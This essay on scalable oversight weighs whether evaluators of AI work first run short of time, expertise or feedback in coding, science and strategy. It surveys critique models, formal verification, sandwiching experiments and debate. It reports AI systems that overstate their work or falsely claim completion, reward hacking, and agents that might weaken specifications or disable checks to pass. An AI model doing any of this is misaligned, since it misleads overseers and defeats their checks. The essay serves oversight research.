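# Which scalable oversight research is urgent, given what human evaluators run out of first in coding, science and strategic advice

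## What evaluators run out of, and the forecast order

An evaluator is a person whose judgement of an AI's output helps train the AI or decides whether the output is used. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training technique, people compare answers from a language model, and a "reward model" learns to predict which answers they would prefer. The developer then adjusts the language model until its answers get high predicted ratings. Once the system is in use, evaluators include the engineer who decides whether to merge its code and the manager who decides whether to act on its advice.

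A mistaken rating can do more damage than mistakenly accepting a single output, because training reinforces whatever earned the rating. If raters regularly mistake a confident tone for competence, the developer ends up with a more confident model. Reward hacking is when a system scores well on the training measure without doing what that measure was meant to capture. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, describes systems that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger tasks and tasks that a program cannot easily check. This is one practitioner's experience, not a measurement, but those are the tasks that human evaluators have to judge.

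Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people reliably judge AI work that is too long, too hard or too plentiful to judge unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the goal as supervision that stays effective after models reach broadly human-level performance. These methods are needed because, as Jan Leike (2023) described in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, models take on harder tasks as AI progresses, while the difficulty of the tasks people can evaluate stays about the same.

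Evaluators run short of different things, and help with one shortage may do nothing for another. The binding limit is the shortage that currently determines the quality of evaluation, so relieving any other shortage would not improve it.

### One system, three jobs

Suppose a manufacturer gives the same AI system three assignments. For the software team, the system rewrites 2,000 lines of the billing program. The engineer who must approve the change knows the program well and would find any serious fault if she had two days. She has an hour, and the next change is already waiting. This is a time limit, meaning that the evaluator could judge the output correctly but doesn't have enough time to do so.

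Buck Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that this is the more central use of scalable oversight. People would eventually understand any single action of the AI, but it takes so many that its overseers have to limit the human labour spent on each, and some faults will be too subtle to find within that limit. The discussion below the essay uses code review as an example. To rate a change, the reviewer has to understand parts of the surrounding code, the tests the AI added and the purpose of the change.

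Our engineer needs to review more code per hour. Automatic tests would help, and so would a critique model (an AI that points out flaws in another AI's output) if it led her to the thirty lines most worth reading. A second engineer would help too, which is a good sign that the shortage is time.

*Execution and Evaluation* (2026), a paper on the economics of checking AI work, contains a simple formula for the squeeze. Let m be the share of checking that machines can do, G the number of outputs, κ the human effort that each output requires and V the human effort available. When V is less than κG,

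checked share = m + (1 − m) × V / (κG).

If machines can do a fifth of the checking and staff can cover half of the rest, the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. If the volume of output doubles and nobody is hired, the share falls to 40%. The formula describes only capacity, so the error rate in the unchecked output could be high or low. Unchecked output also may not pile up in a queue where managers would notice it. In the model of *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a tight budget of time or attention can push workers who are poor at verifying to accept AI output without checking it.

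For the laboratory, the system produces a forty-page physics derivation concluding that a cheap alloy will carry current without resistance at a temperature far above what anyone expected. The research director, a chemist by training, has cleared the whole week to read it. But the argument depends on an approximation that fails for this class of material, and a chemist could study it for days without seeing why. This is an expertise limit, which means the evaluator lacks the knowledge to judge the output in any amount of time they could realistically spend.

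The definition needs the word "affordable" because five years of study would turn the chemist into a physicist. Shlegeris makes the same point: if an action is so subtle that evaluating it would use up a project's whole budget, it no longer matters whether people could have understood it with unlimited time. A specialist would help the director. Where specialists are scarce or can't judge the disputed step either, an AI assistant that explains the step in terms a chemist can test would help. Debate is a more elaborate form of such help, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a judge who knows less than they do.

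The system writes the board a twelve-page memo advising the company to enter the Brazilian market next year through a local partner. The directors have decades of experience in the trade and time to read the memo twice, but they have no way to find out soon whether the advice is good. Sales figures will take three years to become informative, a currency swing could obscure the effect of the decision, and the company will never see how the rejected plan would have gone. This is a feedback limit, which means that nobody can tell good output from bad soon enough because results come late, are noisy or never come.

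The argument for this limit draws heavily on Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error works well for goals that someone can measure quickly. To persuade Bob to vote for Alice, one can try many approaches and keep the ones that work. Trial and error works less well for helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether his vote helped bring about the society he wants. The board is in Bob's position. It can say at once whether the memo is persuasive, and a developer who trains on that reaction will get persuasive memos.

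Hiring more or better directors would not make the sales figures arrive sooner. The developer could instead train the system on decisions whose results are already known. This is outcome-based training, which rewards an AI for how things turned out, such as whether its forecast came true. Where no usable outcome exists, the alternative is process supervision, which rewards the AI for each step of its reasoning or plan that an evaluator approves.

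### How separate the limits are

The examples are tidier than most real work, and the limit depends on the evaluator as well as the job. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) deals with "vibe coding", in which a user describes the desired software in ordinary language and the AI writes it. Reviewing a large codebase takes substantial expertise, so such a user would lack the expertise to review the 2,000-line billing program even with two free days.

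The physics result can also change category if somebody makes the alloy and measures its resistance, because the director then no longer needs to follow the derivation. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that repeated testing has corrected many errors of judgement in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, but has worked less well in psychology. Even in physics the correction can be slow. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light, until Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 led them to abandon it. Science can therefore run short of expertise and feedback at the same time.

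Bowman and colleagues came close to isolating two of the limits in an experiment. They gave one group of people specialised exam questions from a benchmark called MMLU, which mostly tested knowledge that the participants lacked. The other group answered questions about stories of some 5,000 words, which ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and had five minutes for each. Everyone worked both alone and with an unreliable chatbot. The Bowman results cover four people per group and 100 questions per condition:

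| Shortage | Person alone | Best result from the chatbot alone | Person with chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (exam questions) | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| Reading time (long stories) | 49% | 67% | 77% |

The chatbot was a crude form of help, yet it eased both shortages, which counts against pairing each limit too strictly with its own remedy. People short of time asked it for a quotation and then looked for the quotation in the story. Those short of knowledge had no text to check it against, so they tested it by restarting the conversation and asking about each answer choice as a separate true-or-false question. Their confidence was also less reliable. On answers where a group's combined confidence reached its maximum of 99%, the exam group, which was short of knowledge, was right 81% of the time, compared with 88% for the reading group.

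The samples were small and the chatbot dates from 2022, so the gap between 81% and 88% deserves little weight. The researchers also left out one unusually strong participant from each group. The one in the reading group scored 89% unaided, so five minutes was nearly enough time for that person. Since participants saw the correct answer after every question, the experiment did not test a shortage of feedback.

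An economic model puts all three shortages into one expression. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, write the cost of verifying a task as

cost to verify = w(S) × t / S,

where S is the evaluator's accumulated experience, w(S) is the price of that evaluator's time, and t is the delay before the truth comes out. The delay may be milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches and years for a venture capital investment. Experience lowers the cost because a veteran can partly foresee a slow result, although it also raises the veteran's price, sometimes by more than it saves.

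Treating the cost as a product of these factors fits poorly with the idea of a binding limit. A binding shortage would make it useless to relieve the others, but in a product, reducing the delay or the price of time always lowers the cost. The three jobs suggest that some shortages are binding and others can be partly offset. More free time does not turn a chemist into a physicist, but a director who has watched ten foreign ventures fail needs somewhat less feedback on the eleventh.

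### Verifiable and fuzzy tasks

Some tasks are not subject to any of the three limits. A verifiable task is one whose result can be checked objectively and with little effort, for example by running tests or a proof checker. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success, and competent people may disagree about the result. Leike drew this contrast in 2024, placing tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. In a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he describes the evaluator's problem as telling good answers from bad when the truth exists but evaluators usually can't access it and must rely on proxies.

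Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a picture contains a bus, where the rule is difficult to write down but almost anyone can apply it. They worry only about "hard-to-supervise" fuzzy tasks, on which people make systematic errors in judgement.

Different parts of a field also fall at different points on the spectrum. Code may pass its tests and still be something nobody wants to maintain, so *benchmarking real work*, a 2026 post on measuring AI performance, treats a maintainer's decision on whether to merge a change as a gold standard for grading the fuzzier part of programming. In the alloy derivation, a proof checker could in principle confirm the algebra, but not whether the equations describe the alloy. Nearly all of the market advice is fuzzy.

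### The forecast order and its two claims

The forecast is that evaluators will run out of reading time in coding first, then expertise in science, and then feedback on strategic advice. The research priorities would be faster review and critique models for coding, expert assistance and debate for science, and outcome-based training and process supervision for strategic advice.

No single author has made this whole forecast. It combines Shlegeris's argument about the cost of each review, Bowman and colleagues' case for oversight of systems that know more than their overseers, and Christiano's argument about goals that are hard to measure quickly. Catalini and colleagues come closest to giving a sequence, but theirs is a sequence of adoption and does not rank coding, science and strategy. They observe that the first AI products to spread widely were ones whose output people can verify in seconds,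 such as chat, images and short pieces of code, and they expect verification to become the scarce resource as AI systems take on longer and riskier work.

The forecast also combines two claims, one of which could be true without the other. The first is about which limit comes first within a domain, for instance that software reviewers run out of time before they run out of understanding. The second is about which domain loses reliable evaluation first. Coding might well be that domain, but because so many of the people commissioning software cannot read it, rather than because reviewers run out of time. The forecast would then be right about the domain but would lead to the wrong remedy.

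Evaluators of strategic advice may indeed lack feedback, but they lacked it long before AI, when the advice came from consultants. Reliable evaluation of strategy may never have existed, which would put strategy first in the forecast order rather than last. Putting it last is easier to defend if the order refers to when the shortage starts to matter, assuming companies will hand over their large decisions later than their code. Studies of evaluators can't settle that assumption, because it is about how people will use AI.

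People choosing research can use the within-domain claim to judge which method suits a domain, and the cross-domain claim to judge which method is needed soonest. Evidence for one claim is often weak evidence for the other.

There are four competing views about which research should come first. The first is that reviewers' time runs out first, so the urgent work is to make each check faster. The second is that expertise is the earlier or more serious shortage, so research should help evaluators judge work they could not follow alone. The third is that feedback should come first, because more time or knowledge doesn't help when nobody can learn in time whether the output was any good. The fourth is that AI should automate the alignment research people can still check, and that the extra labour should go to the problems they can't check. Leike defends this view in *Alignment is not solved*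 (2026), and Joe Carlsmith examines it at length in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025).

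## The view that reviewers' time runs out first

The main argument that time runs out first comes from Buck Shlegeris, who writes in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that overseers could judge most AI actions if there were not so many of them. On this view, a method is useful if it gives better judgements in the same number of hours, or equally good judgements in fewer.

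The essay is about AI actions in general and does not predict which domain will run short of reviewers' time first. Code review fits its description best, and most methods that save this time are for code.

### The budget for each action

If a project has a fixed number of reviewer hours, the number of actions to judge determines how long reviewers can spend on each, and so how subtle a fault they can find. Shlegeris cares about this limit because he thinks much of the danger lies in the first models powerful enough to transform the world, which may not be much smarter than people. Somebody would probably notice a dangerous action by such a model if the project spent all its reviewer hours on that one action, but a reviewer with twenty minutes might miss it. The argument weakens as models get smarter relative to their reviewers, because at some point extra hours stop helping.

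The standard for "understanding" an action is fairly modest. According to a reply in the discussion below the essay, the reviewer doesn't need to know the best answer to a problem, only how good the AI's answer is. To evaluate an AI that solves mazes, the reviewer would usually need to judge only where it ended up and how long its path was, not each turn.

In training, the time reviewers can spend on each label also depends on how many labels the model needs. A label here is one judgement by the overseers, such as a score or a preference between two proposed actions. Suppose a developer can pay for 10,000 reviewer hours. If training takes 100,000 labels, each gets six minutes. If 5,000 are enough, each gets two hours, and a reviewer can find quite different faults in two hours than in six minutes. The number needed depends on sample efficiency, which is how much a model learns from each label.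 Shlegeris suggests that if larger models learn more per label, developers may do best to buy far fewer labels than they do today and spend far more on each. Shlegeris leaves this open and calls for research on the trade-off between the quality and quantity of labels. One commenter pointed to a paper that found higher sample efficiency in larger reinforcement learning models, though in a multi-agent setting.

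This matters for the forecast order because better sample efficiency would ease the limit on reviewers' time during training but not once the model is in use. A developer can train on a sample of the model's work, but the engineer who decides what to merge has to decide on every change.

Shlegeris also distinguishes two ways a review process can be too slow. It has too little throughput if the budget doesn't produce enough judgements, and too much latency if the judgements arrive too late. A hundred reviewers who each take a week over a change have decent throughput but terrible latency. Hiring more of them would increase throughput but do little for latency. High latency is a problem when an AI agent has to stop and wait for approval of a risky action. It also harms online training, in which the model keeps learning from judgements of its latest behaviour, because late judgements describe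 a model that has already changed.

The essay therefore advises researchers to imagine that they can produce a couple of good labels themselves, slowly and at some expense, rather than none at all. Shlegeris compares this with writing jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules. Researchers can write them, but each takes so long that they can't quickly test a revised model on a fresh batch. The essay also calls for measurements of how the quality of human oversight changes with the resources spent on it, particularly for tasks like searching code for backdoors (deliberately hidden ways into a system).

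### Forty changes and eight hours

An invented example shows how much a critique model could help and what that depends on. Suppose the manufacturer's AI system now submits 40 modest changes a day to the billing program. Each takes 30 minutes to review properly, and the team has eight reviewer hours a day.

Reviewing all 40 changes would take 20 hours, so each day the reviewers get through 16 and leave 24. If the unreviewed changes wait, 120 will have built up after a five-day week, and clearing them would take another seven and a half working days even if the AI submitted nothing new. The team could avoid the delay by merging them without review. It could also spend 12 minutes on every change, which would be enough to find obvious faults but would make subtle ones easy to miss.

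Suppose also that one change in five contains a serious defect, which makes eight a day, and that a full review finds the defect three times out of four. Sixteen changes picked at random contain 3.2 defects on average. The reviewers find 2.4 of them, so 5.6 of the day's eight get through.

Now the team adds a critique model that reads all 40 changes and attaches a warning to the suspicious ones. Its recall, the share of defective changes it flags, is 75%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of sound changes it flags anyway, is 25%. With N changes, D of them defective, recall r, false-alarm rate f and t hours to check one warning,

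hours spent on warnings = t × (r × D + f × (N − D)).

The model produces six correct warnings and eight false ones. If each takes 15 minutes to check, checking them all takes 3.5 hours. The reviewers spend the other 4.5 hours fully reviewing nine unflagged changes, where they find another half a defect on average. About 1.5 defects a day get through, compared with two if the same reviewers had 20 hours and read everything.

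The result is sensitive to the time a warning takes to check:

| Arrangement (8 reviewer hours a day) | Warnings raised | Warnings checked | Defects missed, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critique model | – | – | 5.6 |
| 25% false alarms, 15 minutes per warning | 14 | 14 | 1.5 |
| 75% false alarms, 15 minutes per warning | 30 | 30 | 1.9 |
| 25% false alarms, 1 hour per warning | 14 | 8 | 4.6 |
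| 75% false alarms, 1 hour per warning | 30 | 8 | 6.4 |

Even a very noisy model helps a lot if its warnings are quick to check. When they are slow to check, a fairly accurate model helps only a little, and a noisy one leaves the team worse off than picking changes at random.

An hour is a plausible time for checking a warning on a change that takes half an hour to read. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz (2025) describes several times when a comment looked wrong at first and only an hour of digging showed that it was right. Less patient reviewers would have dismissed those comments. The table assumes that reviewers never dismiss a correct warning. In the best case, misses would rise from 1.5 to 3.5 if they dismissed a third of the correct warnings.

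A critique model also only postpones the shortage. At 15 minutes per warning, the eight hours run out when the AI submits about 91 changes a day, and at that volume the model misses four or five defective changes daily. This is a large gain over the 16 changes the team could review before, but studies of review queues in real firms are a better guide to how quickly the volume of code would use it up.

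### How developers build critique models

A developer who wants to train a critique model on human ratings faces the original problem again, because the raters have to know whether a criticism is correct. If they could easily tell, they would have little need for the critic. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI worked around this problem for CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to criticise short pieces of code written by ChatGPT.

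OpenAI paid contractors to put subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. Each contractor explained their bug as though they had caught it in code review. They also ran an existing critic model on the code and were supposed to keep only bugs that it missed at least one time in three. The same contractor then compared several critiques of the code, and could easily see which ones had found the bug because they knew where it was. OpenAI used these ratings to train critics by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Critics trained without the sabotaged examples did much worse, probably because raters without a known bug to look for often disagreed about which critique was better.

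The finished system, CriticGPT, wrote comments attached to quoted lines of code. In one example, ChatGPT's code was supposed to open files only if they were inside a folder called "safedir". The code checked whether the file's address began with that folder's name. CriticGPT commented that someone could get around the check with a folder called something like "safedir2", which begins with the same letters. A reviewer can confirm a comment like this in a minute.

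Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human contractors 63% of the time on code with bugs that ChatGPT had produced naturally. The figure was above 80% on inserted bugs, but those resemble the training data and are less like the mistakes a model makes by itself. CriticGPT also invented bugs more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, with fewer invented bugs than the model alone. The system generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest predicted rating plus a bonus for each passage it criticised. McAleese and colleagues could raise this bonus to get longer critiques, which caught more real bugs but contained more false ones.

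The human reviewers' results don't fit well with the view that coding evaluators mainly lack time. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, and could run the code and consult manuals. They spent around fifty minutes on each review, and the programs were typically quite short, yet they still missed many of the inserted bugs. The paper attributes this first to their writing fewer comments, then to gaps in their knowledge, such as of particular Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. More time might have helped them write more comments, but to fill the gaps in their knowledge they would have needed to learn the libraries, so some of what the critic supplied was expertise.

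In a further experiment, the team ran the critic over ChatGPT training data that a human rater had marked "flawless", most of it not code, and had people review the answers in which the critic alleged problems. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers agreed that the critique had found a substantial problem. When a second rater looked at flawless-rated answers without critiques, the rating fell enough to indicate a substantial problem only 6% of the time. This shows that a critic can direct reviewers' scarce attention to flawed answers better than random selection would. The gap between the two rates does not measure how much a critique improves a person's judgement of a given answer, because the critic had already picked out suspicious answers for the first group.

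The other experiment used hard competition problems. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions was correct, and could not run the code. Critiques made no significant difference. The researchers suspected this was because they had sampled ChatGPT many times to get a correct solution at all, but gave the critic only one attempt at finding the fault. If they are right, a critique model saves time only if finding a flaw is much easier than producing the work, or if the developer uses much more computation on the critic.

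By December 2025 OpenAI was using a descendant of this work daily. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe the system from the talk in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, and explain that CriticGPT was unsuited to deployment. Earlier reviewers of its kind were mostly given the changed lines and perhaps a little of the surrounding code, which is fast but misses faults that arise where the change meets the rest of the program. The newer reviewer can search all of the project's code and run it. In OpenAI's tests on GPT-5, the model caught more of the serious faults and raised fewer false alarms when it had these abilities, and dedicated training improved the results further.

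The team deliberately chose precision, the share of comments that are correct, over recall. Its reasoning is close to the arithmetic above. A comment is worth making if this quantity is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

If a review comment is 60% likely to be right, would save five hours of repairs, takes 15 minutes to check and wastes another 15 if it is wrong, its expected value is 180 − 15 − 6 = 159 minutes. A note about a typo in a private notebook might be 95% likely to be right but save only one minute and take two to read, so it loses time. Precision also matters because developers stop using a reviewer that is slow or noisy, and its recall then falls to zero. In training, an automatic grader that scores a model's code takes up no developer's attention, so OpenAI prioritises recall over precision and lets the grader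 be oversensitive.

Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is encouraging for a tool that anyone can ignore, but it doesn't measure precision, because authors can ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one. Trębacz found that even experienced engineers had difficulty judging comments on code they did not maintain. The figure also leaves out defects that the reviewer did not comment on. Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer's ability to find faults, but only on faults that people had already identified. It found a large share of them with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. They also report fewer merged changes that later needed repairs, but give no number.

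The results for code written by AI were slightly worse. Authors acted on 46% of comments on changes that OpenAI's coding agent had written entirely, compared with 53% for human-written changes. Reducing the reviewer's computation also lowered its recall of known faults more when a model had written the code. The team concludes that the reviewer is similarly effective on both. That is reasonable, because the seven-point gap could come from authors caring less about code they did not write, but both results were worse for AI-written code. The reviewer and the code generator are the same underlying model, so they may overlook the same things. Training a model to satisfy its reviewer could make this worse. In the invented example, nine full reviews of unflagged changes recovered half a defect because people could see what the model had missed. Trębacz reports that some developers now treat a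 clean automatic review as proof that code is safe, and such developers would skip those nine reviews.

### Replacing reading with proof

Formal verification could save reviewers much more reading than a critique model. Someone writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do, in a language a computer can process. Another person, or now often an AI, writes a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification, and a proof checker confirms each step. The proof applies to every input the specification covers, not just the ones somebody tested.

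Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that formal verification suits AI unusually well. It doesn't matter if a language model writes a nonsensical proof, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The checker is small enough for people to examine thoroughly once. On this view, reviewers should demand a proof and not read AI-written code at all.

Until recently, the effort required made formal verification impractical for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that it used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it many generated inputs (fuzzing).

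The method reused existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that pass an input to the library and watch for a crash. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, an automatic process turned each test into a specification, and Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the program fail. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that there were 239 such tests and that the proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions (checks that programmers write into the code), all within a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Along the way, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let certain inputs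 overflow a memory buffer.

At 200 lines an hour, a person would need 900,000 hours to read the proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), but no one has to read them because a proof checker verifies them. For this kind of property, the per-action budget hardly matters. If an AI rewrites a library, it can prove the same statement about the new version, and the reviewers' share of the work doesn't grow with the amount of code.

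### Who checks the specification

The usual objection is that a proof is only as good as the statement it proves. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that no proof checker can determine whether the mathematical model matches the actual program, or whether the specification describes what people wanted. They work for Runtime Verification, a verification company, so they have some stake in the issue, but their examples are good.

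Researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a program that uses a published method called Raft to keep data consistent across many computers. Claude returned more or less the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. In the same tests, formal models written by leading AI systems were nearly perfect in syntax but scored around 46% on conformance to the real programs.

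Tolmach and Klaus illustrate the other question with an example from Cornish and colleagues' FaithformBench paper, which tests whether AI translates mathematics into formal language faithfully. Cornish and colleagues gave an AI translator the false step that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, since 3^(x+2) is nine times 3^x. The translator added the assumption that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable and a proof checker would accept it. Tolmach and Klaus also cite an agent whose formal versions of graduate-level statements compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful only 60.5% of the time. A reviewer who saw only that the file compiled would be misled about three times in ten.

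An AI under pressure to produce proofs has an incentive to make such mistakes, because proving a weak statement is easier than fixing a bug. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) therefore assumes that any AI agent in its system might weaken a specification until it is trivial, switch off a check or falsely report success. Software can block most of these tricks. The paper relies on human review and tests against programs' observed behaviour to check the specification itself, and it acknowledges that a wrong specification could still get through. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), on security software written by AI agents, has the same remaining risk. Someone therefore still has to read the specification, even though the proof removes the need to read the code.

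Defenders of formal verification can reply that this is much better to have to read. The strongest figures come from *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Google DeepMind system that proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. Its AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, resting on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. That ratio of 250 to 1 slightly overstates the benefit, because without the proof a reviewer would have read Signal's code, not 6.5 million lines. Reading the 26,000 lines would still take one person 130 hours at 200 lines an hour. But some of those lines describe how the processor behaves, and they can be reused for other programs on the same kind of processor. The rest need rereading only when the requirements change.

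The reply also answers most of the objection about models. The Signal proofs and the proofs for the 123 libraries are about the machine code that the processor runs, so no AI had to paraphrase the program first and a faulty compiler could not invalidate the proofs. The proofs in *The Prover Is the Judge* are about source code, so they hold for the running program only if the compiler is correct. With the machine-code approach, people must still trust the description of the processor and its environment, but specialists can test that description against real hardware.

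How well the reply addresses whether the specification says what people wanted depends on the software. Nobody wants a library to crash, so the same short requirement served for all 123 libraries. Security protocols and file formats usually have a published standard, and a reviewer can compare the specification with it line by line. For example, OpenNET also reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code follows its standard.

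The billing program has no published standard. Its engineer could write down that the program must never charge a customer twice for the same invoice, have a colleague check the sentence, and require a new proof with each of the 40 daily changes. That would be an hour well spent. But many of the changes add discounts requested by the sales department, and each new discount needs a new specification. The engineer would have to find out what the sales department meant, including in cases it hadn't thought about, and then judge whether a page of formal logic means the same thing. Few working programmers can read formal logic, so for those changes verification would replace a shortage of time with a shortage of expertise, unless an AI could reliably explain the specification in ordinary language.

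## The view that expertise runs out first

A programmer who can't read formal logic gains nothing from a second hour with the specification. People who think expertise is the more serious shortage expect many evaluators of scientific work to be in this position, like the research director with the alloy derivation. A tool that doubled the director's reading speed would still leave the director unable to evaluate the derivation.

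On this view, research should help judges settle harder questions, even if they settle no more of them per hour. In a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman sets the standard that whenever people rely on an AI's answer, a human should end up fully understanding why it is correct, with the AI serving only as a tool for reaching that understanding. This rules out trusting an answer because the AI is usually right, which may be much of what people have been doing in oversight experiments.

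### How long specialists will be enough

The director could simply ask a physicist. That works for as long as physicists can find the faults in an AI's work, and Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, compared specialists with models at this kind of task. They collected sound and flawed solutions to difficult problems, along with specialists' notes on the errors. Models and other specialists then had to say what was wrong with the flawed ones. The table gives the share of flaws that each described correctly:

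| Material | Best model | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Hard medical exam questions | 80% | 34% |
| US law | 82% | 59% |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 77% | 60% |
| Surgery | 82% | 85% |
| Lojban (an artificial language) | 87% | 87% |

Specialists did best in Lojban, where only one model came close to them. They were also slightly better there at telling sound sentences from flawed ones. The 34% in medicine came from a single clinician, and a panel might have done much better. But the models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the specialists' small leads have probably disappeared.

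The team had no human score for science and mathematics, so it used OpenAI's o3 model as a stand-in and gave it the correct solution next to the flawed one. o3 found the first error in 79% of flawed solutions to graduate-level science questions, compared with 69% for the best model that didn't see the correct solution. Models evidently overlook errors that they can recognise when they have the right answer, but this result doesn't show how well a working scientist would do.

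### Putting a model between novices and experts

If specialists fall behind, someone with less knowledge than the AI will have to judge its work. Researchers can't test this directly on questions no human can answer, because nobody could mark the results. Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues turned it into an experimental design. Researchers choose questions specialists can answer, then keep the specialists away until the end. Cotra named the design "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between the non-experts' and the experts'.

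In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to get reliable medical advice from a language model trained on a lot of research and a lot of nonsense. They can question the model, retrain it or compare its answers, but they can't ask a doctor or open a medical textbook. When the non-experts are satisfied with the advice, doctors assess it. If it is bad, the researchers change the method and try again. They want a method reliable enough for non-experts to succeed on the first attempt, because doctors won't be able to check the advice once AI knows more than they do.

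Bowman and colleagues' own experiment, which used exam questions and long stories, simplified this design in two ways. Participants could talk to the chatbot but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. Expert accuracy appears only as a published estimate, which was 90% for the exam questions. The four assisted participants reached 78% when the researchers pooled their answers and gave confident answers more weight.

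The chatbot also changed the average gap between confidence and accuracy, narrowing it from 17 points to 7 among people short of reading time but widening it from 6 points to 12 among people short of knowledge. The groups were so small that this is only a hint, but it fits the view that missing knowledge is harder to make up for than missing time.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations and suspect that much of the improvement on the exam questions involved no oversight. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and copied the chatbot on the rest. They sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and did best when they sent none. The story questions showed no such pattern.

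A rough calculation shows that this strategy could explain the assisted participants' score. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options will score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25, or 57%, on average, which is what participants scored alone. The chatbot also scored 57% when the researchers put the questions to it directly. If the same person copies the chatbot whenever they don't know the answer, their expected score is 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or 75%, which is what the assisted participants scored.

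The match is partly luck, because the chatbot probably did worse on questions people found hard and better when they questioned it skilfully. The message counts are also weak evidence, since people ask more about hard questions. Still, the main result could have occurred without anyone catching the chatbot in an error. A person who copies the chatbot's answers will also accept every wrong answer on the questions they can't judge, which are the ones that matter for oversight.

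Recchia and colleagues then ran a larger study of their own. They gave 106 UK freelancers 48 two-choice questions each about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, participants read GPT-4's answer and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written for checking that particular answer.

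The group with the list got 73% right and the group without it got 74%. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so participants, who each spent about 16 hours on research, would have done at least as well by copying its answers. Their confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers rose after they researched them, though less than their confidence in its correct ones. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer. Specialists who examined the lists for the questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of the points would lead a non-expert towards the truth.

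This is the most direct evidence that a judge who lacks the concepts can't make up for it with extra hours. It is limited because it covers 20 minutes rather than a week, and GPT-4 is an old model. But Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method had beaten a simple baseline, where one leading model picks an answer and argues for it.

### Settling ten steps by judging one

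In the freelancers' study, nobody with enough knowledge to find the fault in GPT-4's answer had a reason to look for it. Debate adds an opponent with both the knowledge and the reason. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AIs answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human decides which of them said the most true and useful things. One AI's win is the other's loss, and the verdict is the reward in training. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

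Suppose the alloy derivation has ten steps and concludes that the alloy loses all electrical resistance below 166 kelvin (−107 °C). One AI, Alice, defends this conclusion and another, Bob, attacks it. Alice states the intermediate result near the middle of the disputed steps, and Bob has to say whether it is already wrong. If it is, the error must come before that point; otherwise it must come after.

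| Exchange | Alice gives the result after | Bob's reply | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Step 5 | Correct | 6 to 10 |
| 2 | Step 8 | Wrong | 6 to 8 |
| 3 | Step 7 | Wrong | 6 and 7 |
| 4 | Step 6 | Correct | 7 |

Both sides now accept step 6, which found that the strength of the interaction between the metal's electrons and the vibrations of its atoms is λ = 1.0. Step 7 puts this number into a textbook formula for the temperature at which resistance disappears:

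T = 1.13 × Θ × e^(−1/λ).

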